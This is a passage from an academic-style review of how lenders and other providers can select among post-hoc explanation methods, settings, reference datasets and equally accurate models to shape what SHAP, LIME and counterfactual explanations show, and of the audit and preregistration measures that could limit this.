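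Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, attribute the failures to the task itself. If a model may be arbitrarily complex, an explanation of one decision reveals little about its other decisions, even if the provider is honest. They think this may not matter much in debugging but is a serious problem in legal settings, where people expect explanations to be reliable. On this view, the recipient also needs some assurance that the model is fairly simple or stable.

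### What an examiner can check

The second argument in the 2022 paper is against having an outside examiner check the explanations. An examiner who cannot query the model cannot tell whether an explanation has anything to do with it. For example, the bank could send "low income" to every refused applicant who earns less than average, whatever the model based its decision on. If the examiner can query the model, they do not need the bank's explanations and would do better to test the decisions directly.

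Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access. In the minimal scenario, the examiner can describe any applicant, real or hypothetical, and receive the model's decision and the bank's explanation, but can't see how either was computed, the code, or the training data. The examiner can still check whether the explanations fit the decisions, for example by making the change that a counterfactual recommends, or by seeing whether nearly identical applicants get similar explanations. A group of applicants could make a more limited check by pooling their letters. Raidl and colleagues argue that such tests can establish at best a weak kind of "sincerity", meaning that the explanation is consistent with the prediction, so a true but selective explanation would pass.

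With the same access, the examiner could submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in ethnicity and count how often the decisions differ. They could also compare approval rates between groups on a dataset they choose, either for all applicants or only for those who repaid. Bordt and colleagues note that such tests may closely resemble some explanation methods, with the important difference that the examiner designs and runs them. The researchers leave open whether query access is enough to assess everything that is legally relevant.

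In the fully transparent scenario, the examiner also gets the source code and the training data. They can confirm that the bank implemented its explanation method properly and with sensible settings, which rules out the cruder kinds of manipulation. They still can't show that the bank chose the correct explanation, because there isn't one. Many decisions in building the model have no correct answer either. If the bank's neural network predicts well, the examiner has little basis for insisting on a different design, even though another design would have produced different explanations. With enough staff and money, the examiner can retrain the model and run powerful tests, but Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the bank's explanations here too.

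Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Someone who can't query the model may still be able to check an explanation against facts they know. In another example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. The bank might tell her it would have approved her if her debt-to-income ratio had been below a certain figure. If she knows her ratio is already below it, she has found the error. She needs some luck, because the bank might have sent a counterfactual about something else. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

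Direct testing works well for an examiner who knows what to test. An examiner would readily think of ethnicity, but might need an explanation to suggest testing for something less obvious, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. Explanations might also save queries when an examiner can make only a few. These are good reasons for examiners to run their own explanation methods, but they hardly justify relying on explanations that the bank selects. In their 2024 paper, Bordt and colleagues recommend measuring fairness directly and using explanations, if at all, to find out why a model is unfair.

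If the provider should have no discretion, the 2022 paper recommends forbidding black boxes and using models simple enough to read. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The two-condition lending rule gives their view some support. The reason for a refusal under that rule is ambiguous, but an applicant who can read the rule doesn't need the lender's summary of it, although the lender still chooses which readable rule to adopt.

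### Whether explanations are enough to overturn a decision

Later papers examine what an applicant could do with an explanation even if the provider were honest. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself. But LIME fits its surrogate to the model's own outputs, so a strange result in the surrogate can still indicate an error in the model. However, that error may affect someone other than the applicant.

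Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this difficulty precise. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that someone with features $x$ will repay, and let $\tau$ be the lowest probability the bank accepts. The correct decision given those features, $d(x)$, is to lend if $p(x) > \tau$. The bank doesn't know $p$, so it uses a model's estimate $\hat{p}$. It may also hold inaccurate data about the applicant, $\tilde{x}$ instead of $x$. Its actual decision, $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$, is to lend if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$. An applicant has good grounds for overturning the decision if

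$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d(x)$$

This holds the bank to its own standard, since the bank chose $\tau$. To find a mistake of this kind, the applicant would have to combine the explanation with a rule of thumb about how lending should work. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the rule of thumb is correct, the combination shows only that an error exists somewhere among similar cases.

Suppose a counterfactual shows a rejected applicant that the bank would have lent to someone who earned £100 more. If £100 should make no difference, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Or suppose LIME shows the chance of approval rising with the size of the loan requested. If larger loans are riskier and LIME's approximation is close enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some similar applicant, though the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. A third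 theorem gives a similar result for anchors, which are rules that keep the decision the same in nearly all similar cases.

Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so the bank could accept all of this and still refuse the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that are stronger:

| What the applicant has | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A LIME weight that points the wrong way | The estimate is wrong for some similar case |
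| A nearly identical case with the opposite decision | The decision is wrong for one of the two |
| Disagreement among equally well-supported models | The decision has at least a certain chance of being wrong |
| A mistake in their data that changed the result | The decision is wrong, if the model is right |
| Relevant facts the model did not consider | The decision is wrong once those facts count |

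The third row involves training many models by the same procedure, varying only choices that the bank has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random starting point. Suppose 60% of these models refuse the applicant and 40% approve. If the correct decision is to approve, a model drawn at random is wrong 60% of the time, and if the correct decision is to refuse, it is wrong 40% of the time. The chance of error is therefore at least 40%. This disagreement among equally good models gives the applicant a reason to object, whereas in the 2022 argument the abundance of such models helps the bank by giving it more ways to obtain a convenient explanation.

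The last row covers what people already do when they argue with a human decision-maker. If a detection program flags a student for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence does not make decisions wrong more often on average, as long as the predictions make the best possible use of that evidence.

These results support the conclusion of the 2022 paper without relying on its fourth step, because they apply even if the bank made no choices to its own advantage. Their standard is also high, since the evidence must justify reversing the decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to start a review, which an error among similar cases might provide. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside discrimination, where the applicant doesn't have to show that they would have repaid. If changing only the applicant's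 ethnicity changes the decision, that is a serious objection even to an accurate model.

An explanation can also help someone find the stronger kinds of evidence. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave him with too much iron. His diagnosis is the reason to reject the prediction, but without the counterfactual he might not have known it was relevant.

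Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the two parties' goals are aligned: the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and those people want to convince it that they will. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when interests conflict. Who supplies the evidence matters most when it comes from multiple models. They recommend choosing these models at random from the plausible, accurate ones, without regard to the applicant's details. But the bank would normally train the models and could decide which ones count as plausible.

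## Choosing the explanation of a fixed model

A bank with a fixed model can still choose how to explain the model's decisions to applicants. It picks an explanation method, the settings for that method and, in many cases, a reference dataset to compare the applicant with. Each choice can change the explanation, even though the model, the decision and the applicant's details stay the same.

### Methods that disagree

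Bordt and colleagues compared four explanation methods on a single prediction. They trained a gradient boosted tree, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on individual data from the 1994 US census to predict from 12 features whether someone earned more than $50,000. The model classified 87% of the people in the test data correctly. For one person, a version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to capital gains. LIME and a second version of SHAP each gave yet another answer. The person was one of the first six in the test data, and the paper shows the results for all six, so this was not a rare case found by a long search.

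Bordt and colleagues agree that explanation methods measure different things and are bound to differ, and argue that this gives the provider a choice of explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

Researchers call this the disagreement problem. The name comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, who interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then measured disagreement among six methods. Their simplest measure is the share of the top $k$ features that explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

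$$\text{feature agreement}(A, B, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Two lists of five features that share three have an agreement of 0.6. This measure can overstate agreement when there are few features to choose from. One of the datasets described criminal defendants with only seven features, so any two lists of five had to share at least three. The full rankings are more informative. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for more than one defendant, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and it was severe on news articles, where every word is a feature.

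Some methods agreed closely. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, had an average rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A bank that uses whichever method suits it therefore breaks no settled professional standard.

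Counterfactuals give a provider even more choice. Bordt and colleagues found 100 or more per person in the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, and a provider could generate that many with a single method. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one refusal from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed a single feature out of 14, another changed all 14, including the applicant's sex, and a third found no counterfactual. By switching algorithms, a provider could bring any feature into the explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods produce significantly different counterfactuals and that no method is best overall. It favours combining several methods to give people a varied set, but this would help an applicant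 only if the bank sent the whole set.

### Settings and random seeds

A provider that always uses the same method still has to set it up. For example, it has to decide whether to fill in absent features with the dataset's average or with a value predicted from the other features. Each option is sensible in some settings, but *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) found that they can give very different explanations.

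Counterfactual methods need a rule for deciding which change is smallest. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. She would have got it if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. She would also have got it if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been a year older. The first change involves two features and the second involves three, so a lender that prefers fewer changes should give the first as its explanation. If the lender instead rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measures straight-line distance, the second change is smaller, at 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both rules are standard, and a lender that sees both explanations before choosing a rule can pick the one that keeps sex out of the explanation it gives her.

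Many methods also use random numbers. Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider can run such a method repeatedly until it produces a convenient explanation. Avoiding certain features doesn't always make the explanation look worse. Hinns and colleagues ran a popular counterfactual method with many random seeds, sometimes letting it change any feature and sometimes only the non-sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the restricted version needed fewer changes on average. This can happen because the method stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and having fewer options sometimes leads it to a better one.

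### The reference dataset

The effect of the reference dataset is easiest to see in a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a bank scores applicants by

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{income} - 10 \times \text{postcode flag}$$

Income is in thousands of pounds, and the flag is 1 for people in certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. The applicant has an income of 30 and a flag of 1, so the score is $15 - 10 = 5$. The cut-off is 20, so the bank refuses the loan.

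To compute SHAP values, assume that the procedure fills in absent features with values from the reference dataset. Learning feature $i$ then changes the expected score by its coefficient $\beta_i$ times the gap between the applicant's value $x_i$ and the reference average $\bar{x}_i$. In a linear model this change is the same whichever other features are already known, so every term in SHAP's average is equal and

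$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

In the whole population, the average income is 50 and the average flag is 0.2, so the attribution to income is $0.5 \times (30 - 50) = -10$ and the attribution to postcode is $-10 \times (1 - 0.2) = -8$. Among people with the applicant's own postcode, the average income is 32 and everyone's flag is 1, so the attributions are $0.5 \times (30 - 32) = -1$ and $-10 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. The table adds a third comparison, with applicants who only just passed.

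| Reference dataset | Average income | Average flag | Average score | Attribution to income | Attribution to postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 50 | 0.2 | 23 | −10 | −8 |
| Applicant's own postcode | 32 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 44 | 0.1 | 21 | −7 | −9 |

Each of the three rows correctly answers a different question. The first explains why the applicant scored 18 points below the average person, and the second why they scored one point below their neighbours. Income is the bigger factor in the first row and postcode in the third, although US rules would let a lender compare the applicant with either group.

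The zero in the second row is correct, but it gives no information about whether the bank penalises people for their postcode. It would still be zero if the penalty were 1,000 points instead of 10, because everyone in the comparison receives the same penalty. The zero therefore has a weight of 1 as evidence that the model ignores postcode, whether or not the bank chose the comparison because the penalties were equal.

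By choosing the reference dataset, the provider can set the attribution to postcode anywhere from −10 to 0. The attribution is $-10(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the share of the dataset with a flag of 1. Merrick and Taly prove more generally that when SHAP fills in absent features from a reference dataset, its attributions are the average of those it would give using each member of the dataset separately. The provider can therefore change the attributions by choosing which members to include.

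Averaging can also hide a feature unintentionally. Merrick and Taly explained why a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. On average, the hour of the day had an attribution of only 3, while temperature had 47. But in more than 60% of the individual comparisons with other hours, the hour of the day had the largest attribution. It raised the prediction in some comparisons and lowered it in others, and these effects cancelled out in the average.

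Bordt and colleagues give an example with two population groups, in which the SHAP explanation for a person from the first group depends on whether the reference dataset contains only that group or everyone. Changing the dataset moves almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other. Merrick and Taly found a smaller effect with real loan data. When they compared a rejected borrower with all applications, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00 to two decimal places. When they used only accepted applications, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, while the largest attribution, to recently opened accounts, rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. A borrower who saw only the first set of attributions might have concluded that paying off debts would make no difference.

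### What providers gain from the choice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warned early on that deciding which features to highlight gives decision-makers unchecked power. Goethals and colleagues list several ways a provider could use this power. The most familiar is to avoid liability by hiding discrimination or shifting blame. After a crash, for example, the maker of a self-driving car could choose an explanation that emphasises the weather or another driver's mistake over a design flaw.

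Whoever chooses the explanation can also gain when nothing is wrong with the model. A lender could give applicants it likes easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and tell others to double their income. Both groups would get true explanations of the same model's decisions, but only the first could easily reapply and succeed. A recruiter could tell rejected candidates that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, and sell advertising space beside the letter to a company that teaches it. A lender could also choose the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable interest rate.

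Goethals and colleagues present these as scenarios and don't report any company doing such things. They expect some choices to be easier to spot than others. Customers who compared letters would notice if one had a chart of attributions and another had a counterfactual, but they would be much less likely to notice that the bank had changed a setting or rerun the same method.

### The best of ten explanations

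When the provider can choose the explanation, how much the recipient loses depends on how many explanations the provider can choose from. In an invented example, a preset method gives a clean explanation for 90% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones. A clean explanation then has an evidential weight of $0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5$, which should raise an examiner's confidence that the model is acceptable from 70% to about 91%.

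Now suppose the provider can make $k$ tries and shows a clean explanation if it gets at least one. If the tries are independent, an acceptable model fails to produce a clean explanation with probability $0.1^k$ and an unacceptable one with probability $0.8^k$. The weight becomes

$$\frac{1 - 0.1^k}{1 - 0.8^k}$$

For ten tries, the numerator is almost exactly 1 and the denominator is $1 - 0.107 = 0.893$, so the weight is about 1.12. The examiner's confidence should rise only from 70% to 72%.

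| Tries | Clean result for an unacceptable model | Evidential weight | Examiner's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 91% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.75 | 87% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.05 | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 72% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 70% |

Most of the reduction in weight comes from the first few explanations a provider tries. A provider that can choose between just two independent explanations already cuts the weight from 4.5 to 2.75.

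But real explanations of the same model are correlated, so the recipient usually loses less than this from ten tries. Some are near-duplicates, like those from LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs. If ten explanations have only as much variety as three independent ones, the weight is about 2.05.

Explanations are also correlated because some faults are harder to hide than others. Suppose half of the unacceptable models depend so heavily on the forbidden feature that no method gives a clean explanation, while each try has a 40% chance of a clean result for the other half. A single try still comes out clean for 20% of unacceptable models, as before. With ten tries, the provider can almost always find a clean explanation for the second half but never for the first, so it succeeds for about 50% of unacceptable models, and the weight is about 2. A clean explanation picked by the provider is therefore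 still useful evidence against the worst faults, but almost no evidence against the milder ones.

However, a provider that can look through a long list of counterfactuals can try more than ten, and doesn't have to choose them at random. The examiner usually can't tell how many the provider tried, so has to guess that number, $k$, before deciding how much to believe the explanation.

### Fixing the explanation in advance

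An examiner could avoid the guesswork by specifying the method, settings, reference dataset and random seed before the bank runs anything. The bank then gets only one try, and the weight of a clean explanation in the example returns to 4.5. This answers much of the worry about ambiguity.

Disclosure after the event is much weaker. Goethals and colleagues suggest, as a short-term measure, that regulators require providers to reveal their method and settings, but they accept that this would remove only some of the providers' freedom to choose an explanation. A bank that made ten tries could truthfully reveal the settings of the one it liked, and the weight would still be 1.12. Hinns and colleagues similarly point out that an auditor can rerun the stated procedure to confirm that it produces the explanation the bank sent, but can't find out what other runs the bank left out. For methods that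 use random numbers, they recommend that providers declare the seeds in advance or combine results from many seeds.

A rule set in advance can still require an uninformative explanation. If a regulator told every bank to compare applicants with people from their own postcode, no bank could choose a comparison to suit itself, but every attribution to postcode would be zero, whether or not the model used it. Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the comparison, as a student who got a B+ might ask how their work differed from work that got an A−. The bank then can't choose the comparison, but an applicant who asked why they had scored below their neighbours would get the same uninformative zero for postcode, so someone still has to work out which explanation is worth requiring.

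The bank may also influence what goes into the reference dataset, even if the rule is to include all applicants, because it keeps the file of applicants and its advertising and preliminary checks affect who is in it. If people with flagged postcodes made up 60% of the file instead of 20%, the attribution to postcode in the worked example would shrink from −8 to −4 with no change to the model. An examiner can prevent this by supplying the dataset.

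An explanation can also depend on how the data is represented, which is easier to overlook. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model and SHAP fixed and changed only how they represented age. For one person in a US census dataset, age was the most important feature when they used exact ages. When they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, it fell to fifth. A 30-year-old may stand out in a dataset where few people are that young, but not once they are grouped into a broad range of younger people.

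Analysts often group ages for good reasons, so an auditor might not question it. Hwang and colleagues also searched for groupings that would make age look less important, and checked whether the attributions still added up to the model's original decision, which they did for at least 88% of people. Merging racial categories could have an even larger effect. In a dataset on public health insurance, putting Black and White people in one category brought the importance attributed to race close to zero, and the explanations still matched the decision for 98% of people.

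Some of this movement could have been random variation between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this by comparing the effect of grouping ages with that of rerunning the same method. KernelSHAP's attribution to age moved by more than its random noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did in only two. Grouping changed the predicted class in 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but most cases got a materially different SHAP attribution. An examiner who checked only that the decisions had stayed the same would have missed the change in attributions. To prevent such changes, the examiner also has to specify the form of the inputs, which requires knowing how the bank prepares its data.

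Even when the explanation method is fixed, the bank can still choose a different model that makes the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies this case by holding SHAP constant while varying the model. An examiner could try to make this harder by requiring several methods and checking that they agree, but agreement would not by itself be good evidence that the explanations are right. It could reflect how the bank trained the model, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can train a model to make explanation methods agree about it.

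## Choosing among equally accurate models

A bank that has to explain its decisions in a prescribed way can still choose its model. Most prediction tasks have many models that are about equally accurate, and the same explanation method can produce a different explanation of the same decision for each model.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians named this effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. A Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, define it as

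$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{f : L(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L^*\}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, which measures its errors on data it was not trained on. The loss of the best model is $L^*$, and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$. If the best credit model has a loss of 0.100 and the tolerance is 2%, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.102.

Someone has to choose the tolerance, meaning how much models can differ in accuracy and still count as equally accurate. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) show in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that the set of such models grows very quickly as the tolerance rises. They treat models that make the same predictions as a single model. Models that reach the same predictions in different ways can have different explanations, so a provider may have even more to choose from than this count suggests.

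Developers end up with different models because they make many choices that have no single right answer. They pick a model family, such as neural networks or boosted trees, and set its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees). They also prepare the data, for example by dropping applicants with missing values, and many training methods start from a random seed. Chou and colleagues varied all of these for four standard datasets on lending, income and reoffending. With a tolerance of 1%, between 26 and 275 of their candidate models qualified as equally accurate for each dataset.

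Two models can use different features and be equally accurate if those features are closely correlated. In the scoring rule from the previous section, the bank takes half the applicant's income in thousands and subtracts 10 for certain postcodes. Suppose nearly everyone from those postcodes applies through one branch, and hardly anyone else does. A model that subtracts 10 for that branch instead of for the postcodes will make almost the same decisions and be about as accurate.

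Now take an applicant who lives in one of the postcodes and used the branch, and compare them with the whole population, of whom 20% live there and 20% used the branch. With the same method and the same reference dataset, SHAP gives these attributions:

| Model | Attribution to postcode | Attribution to branch |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 10 for postcode | −8 | 0 |
| Subtracts 5 for each | −4 | −4 |
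| Subtracts 10 for branch | 0 | −8 |

All three rows are correct. A bank that does not want to mention postcode can adopt the branch model. An examiner who reruns SHAP with the prescribed settings will then confirm that postcode has a SHAP value of zero, although the bank will still refuse people from those postcodes about as often as before.

### How much explanations differ in practice

Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a real diabetes dataset. The two models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Their SHAP attributions could still be quite different, even for a patient who got the same prediction from both.

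Counterfactuals also depended on the model. Bordt and colleagues used a boosted tree to generate a varied set of them for a typical person in the German Credit dataset. Fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. If the bank switched models between two applications, an applicant who had followed its advice could easily be refused again. On a breast cancer dataset, the linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single measurement and the random forest had none, although their error rates were similar.

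Each of these comparisons involves one pair of models on one dataset, so they show that large differences occur but not how common they are. One cause is that many explanation methods run the model on unrealistic combinations of features, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Training data contain few such cases, so two accurate models can make different predictions for them.

More data can bring explanations closer together. For each of five datasets, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, trained the three best-performing types of model on larger and larger samples. With fewer than 128 cases, the SHAP explanations varied widely. They generally converged as the samples grew, except on one dataset where no model predicted well and another where the explanations agreed almost from the start.

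This is reassuring when developers choose models for accuracy alone, but less so when a bank may use any model within 1% of the best. In the branch example, a larger sample might show that the postcode model is very slightly more accurate, but the bank could still use the branch model because it would be within that 1%.

### X-hacking

Scientists use the term p-hacking for trying many statistical analyses and reporting one that gives a significant result. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) coined the title's term for a similar practice, choosing a model because its explanation supports a conclusion the analyst already wanted. A reviewer might accept every modelling decision, but the analyst deceives readers by leaving out the other models.

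To see how often this is possible, Sharma and colleagues trained a standard random forest on each of 23 datasets and noted its most important feature according to SHAP. They then used AutoML software, which automatically builds and compares many models, and examined the models that were more accurate than the random forest. That feature stayed in the top three in all of these models for about a third of the datasets, and dropped out of the top three in almost all of them for a similar share. In a longer search covering the four most important features in each dataset, they found no sufficiently accurate alternative for 20 of the 92 features, which they count as robust.

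The random forest used default settings, so some of the other models may have been much better than it rather than equally good. Where nearly all of the other models had different top features from the random forest, the random forest was the unusual one. An analyst who reported only its explanation would then have misled people, even without searching for a model that gave a preferred explanation.

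The direction of an effect could also differ between models. In data on heart disease, some models that were more accurate than the random forest associated greater height with lower risk. Other models, including the random forest, showed the opposite or no clear trend.

Simulations by Sharma and colleagues confirmed that credit could move from one feature to another without any loss of accuracy when the two carried much the same information, but not when a feature's information was unavailable from any other. A bank can therefore most easily hide its use of postcode if it also holds several other features that reveal where people live. The researchers present no evidence that anyone has hidden a feature's use this way outside an experiment.

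The choice of software also affects how far explanations vary. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two AutoML packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each set of near-best models they calculated

$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_{f}\;\frac{\text{near-best models that rank } f \text{ among their top } k \text{ features}}{\text{all near-best models}}$$

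In this formula, $f$ is a feature. A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is in the top $k$ for only 40% of the models. AutoGluon produced larger sets, and with a small tolerance its scores were close to zero for most datasets. H2O's sets were smaller, but their scores were higher and varied more between datasets. The comparison is imperfect because memory problems limited H2O to 20 models and the team measured importance differently for some of them. If near-best models disagree about which features are important, an honest user who simply accepts the top model gets an explanation that depends partly on luck.

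A model's owner can sometimes manipulate the explanation without losing accuracy even when the score is zero, although Woźnica and colleagues interpret zero as ruling this out. Suppose a bank has ten near-best models. All ten have income among their top three features, and five also have postcode there. The score is zero because of income, but the bank can still keep postcode out of the explanation by choosing one of the other five models. An examiner worried about postcode needs the share of models with postcode in their top three, which is 50%.

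### Which disclosures reveal that a provider picked its model

A regulator might hope to prevent this by demanding more information. Chou and colleagues compared what an examiner could detect with increasing amounts of it, assuming that providers avoid outright lies because the penalties are severe:

| What the examiner receives | Whether it reveals that the provider picked the model for its output |
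|---|---|
| Documentation and the model's outputs | No, because a vague phrase such as "model search" covers what happened |
| The ability to query the model as well | No, because the model answers every query consistently |
| The training data and code as well | No, because retraining produces the same model |
| A search plan registered in advance as well | Yes, if the model does not come from the registered search |

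An examiner with the training data and code can detect that someone altered a model by hand after training, because retraining gives a different model. But if the provider picked the model from many, the code does produce it, and the examiner sees no trace of the others, just as with discarded explanations.

The bank can supply the missing information by registering a plan before it trains any models. In the plan, it states which models it will try and how it will choose among them, for example by taking the one with the lowest loss. The examiner can then follow the plan and check whether it produces the bank's model.

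Chou and colleagues also measured how much a provider could gain by choosing among models. They counted the people for whom at least one model with a loss within 1% of the reference model's made the opposite decision. Such a model existed for 5% of people in a US census dataset, 13% of applicants for home-equity credit, 38% of criminal defendants and 49% of applicants in the German Credit data. When the models also had to do well on several other measures, including one of fairness between groups, these figures fell to 3%, 9%, 23% and 35%. The figures cover only decisions, and explanations can differ even when all the models make the same decision.

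Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards in areas such as credit scoring, insurance, hiring and bail. None required anyone to register a plan in advance, although some researchers do so voluntarily. Every area required some documentation, and in most, a regulator or court could demand data or code.

They recommend registration for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, and point to drug trials in the United States as a precedent. Registration suits deployed models less well, because companies keep updating them and may change what they are trying to predict. For these models, the recommendation is to keep dated versions, so that people can examine the version that made a disputed decision.

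Registration would be harder to enforce against a bank than against a drug company. A drug company registers its plan before the trial has produced any data, but a bank already has years of loan records, so it could try out models in private and then register a plan that leads to the one it prefers. An examiner could make this private testing less useful by supplying the random seeds or by requiring the bank to train on new data. The plan also has to select a single model, because a plan that allows any model within 5% of the best would let the bank choose among them.

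### Whether the explanation is at fault

In the branch example, SHAP correctly shows that the branch model ignores postcode. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations should differ when models work differently, a principle they call model relativism. On this view, a good method should produce varied explanations within a Rashomon set, and any fault lies in how the provider selected the model.

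They criticise common ways of scoring explanations for ignoring such differences. Suppose one linear model gives its two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Scores based only on the order and sign of the weights will rate the same explanation equally well for both models. But the larger weight is 2.3 times the smaller in the first model and 1.7 times in the second, which someone choosing between the models might want to know.

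Model relativism is convincing as an account of what an explanation should report, but how much the report helps an examiner depends on what they want to know. If the rule is that the bank may not use postcode as an input, a correct explanation of the branch model is good evidence of compliance, even if the bank chose the model because it leaves postcode out. If the examiner wants to know whether the bank puts people from certain areas at a disadvantage, the same explanation is almost worthless, because the branch model still disadvantages them. An explanation of one hand-picked model is also weak evidence for a scientific claim, such as that tall people have less heart disease, because the claim is about people rather than the model.

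Rawal and colleagues also hold that an explanation should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic cases, and they propose a test called AXE that uses only real ones. AXE takes the feature or features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases in the dataset most similar to the explained case on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for them predict its output for the explained case. Under AXE, an explanation is good if its top features predict the model's outputs well.

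AXE, a measure of explanation quality, was tested on ten models that relied on race or sex but were designed to make SHAP or LIME point to a harmless feature. Explanations that named the real feature scored at least 0.95, and those that named a harmless one scored at most 0.77, so AXE ranked the correct explanation higher every time. Two older measures, which change a feature and record how far the output moves, were wrong in half of the tests.

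However, AXE is much less helpful when features overlap. A person's branch predicts the branch model's decisions about as well as their postcode does, so explanations that cite either one would get similar scores. The harmless features in the ten tests predicted the outputs far less well than race or sex did, so they were easier to rule out. An examiner concerned about disadvantage might still find AXE useful here, because a high score for postcode would show that the bank's decisions follow postcode closely, whichever feature the model uses.

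Model relativism also assumes that different explanations reflect real differences between models. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this assumption on datasets of Californian house prices and wine quality. They took all the models within 15% of the lowest error, 16 for houses and 27 for wine, and compared them in pairs. SHAP gave the two models different top features in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. If those differences were real, each model should have been more sensitive than the other to its own top feature. This was not the case in 76% of the disagreements about houses and 66% of those about wine.

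Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences often come from the explanation method rather than the models. SHAP compares a case with a reference dataset rather than shifting one feature and measuring the effect, so a mismatch between the two does not prove that the attribution is wrong. Both datasets were also fairly simple. But if the finding holds more widely, a provider that searches among equally accurate models may find a more convenient explanation without any change in how the model behaves, and the fault then lies partly with the explanation.

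LIME ranked the same feature highest for almost every pair of models. This could mean that one feature dominates, or that LIME misses differences between the models.

### Asking for the whole range

An overseer can avoid relying on the bank's choice by asking what all the accurate models have in common. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a measure of how much a single model relies on a feature:

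$$\text{reliance} = \frac{\text{loss after scrambling the feature}}{\text{loss on the original data}}$$

Scrambling a feature means giving each person the value of someone else chosen at random, so that the feature no longer carries information about the outcome. A reliance of 1 means the model does just as well without that information, and a reliance of 2 means its loss doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all models of a given type in the Rashomon set.

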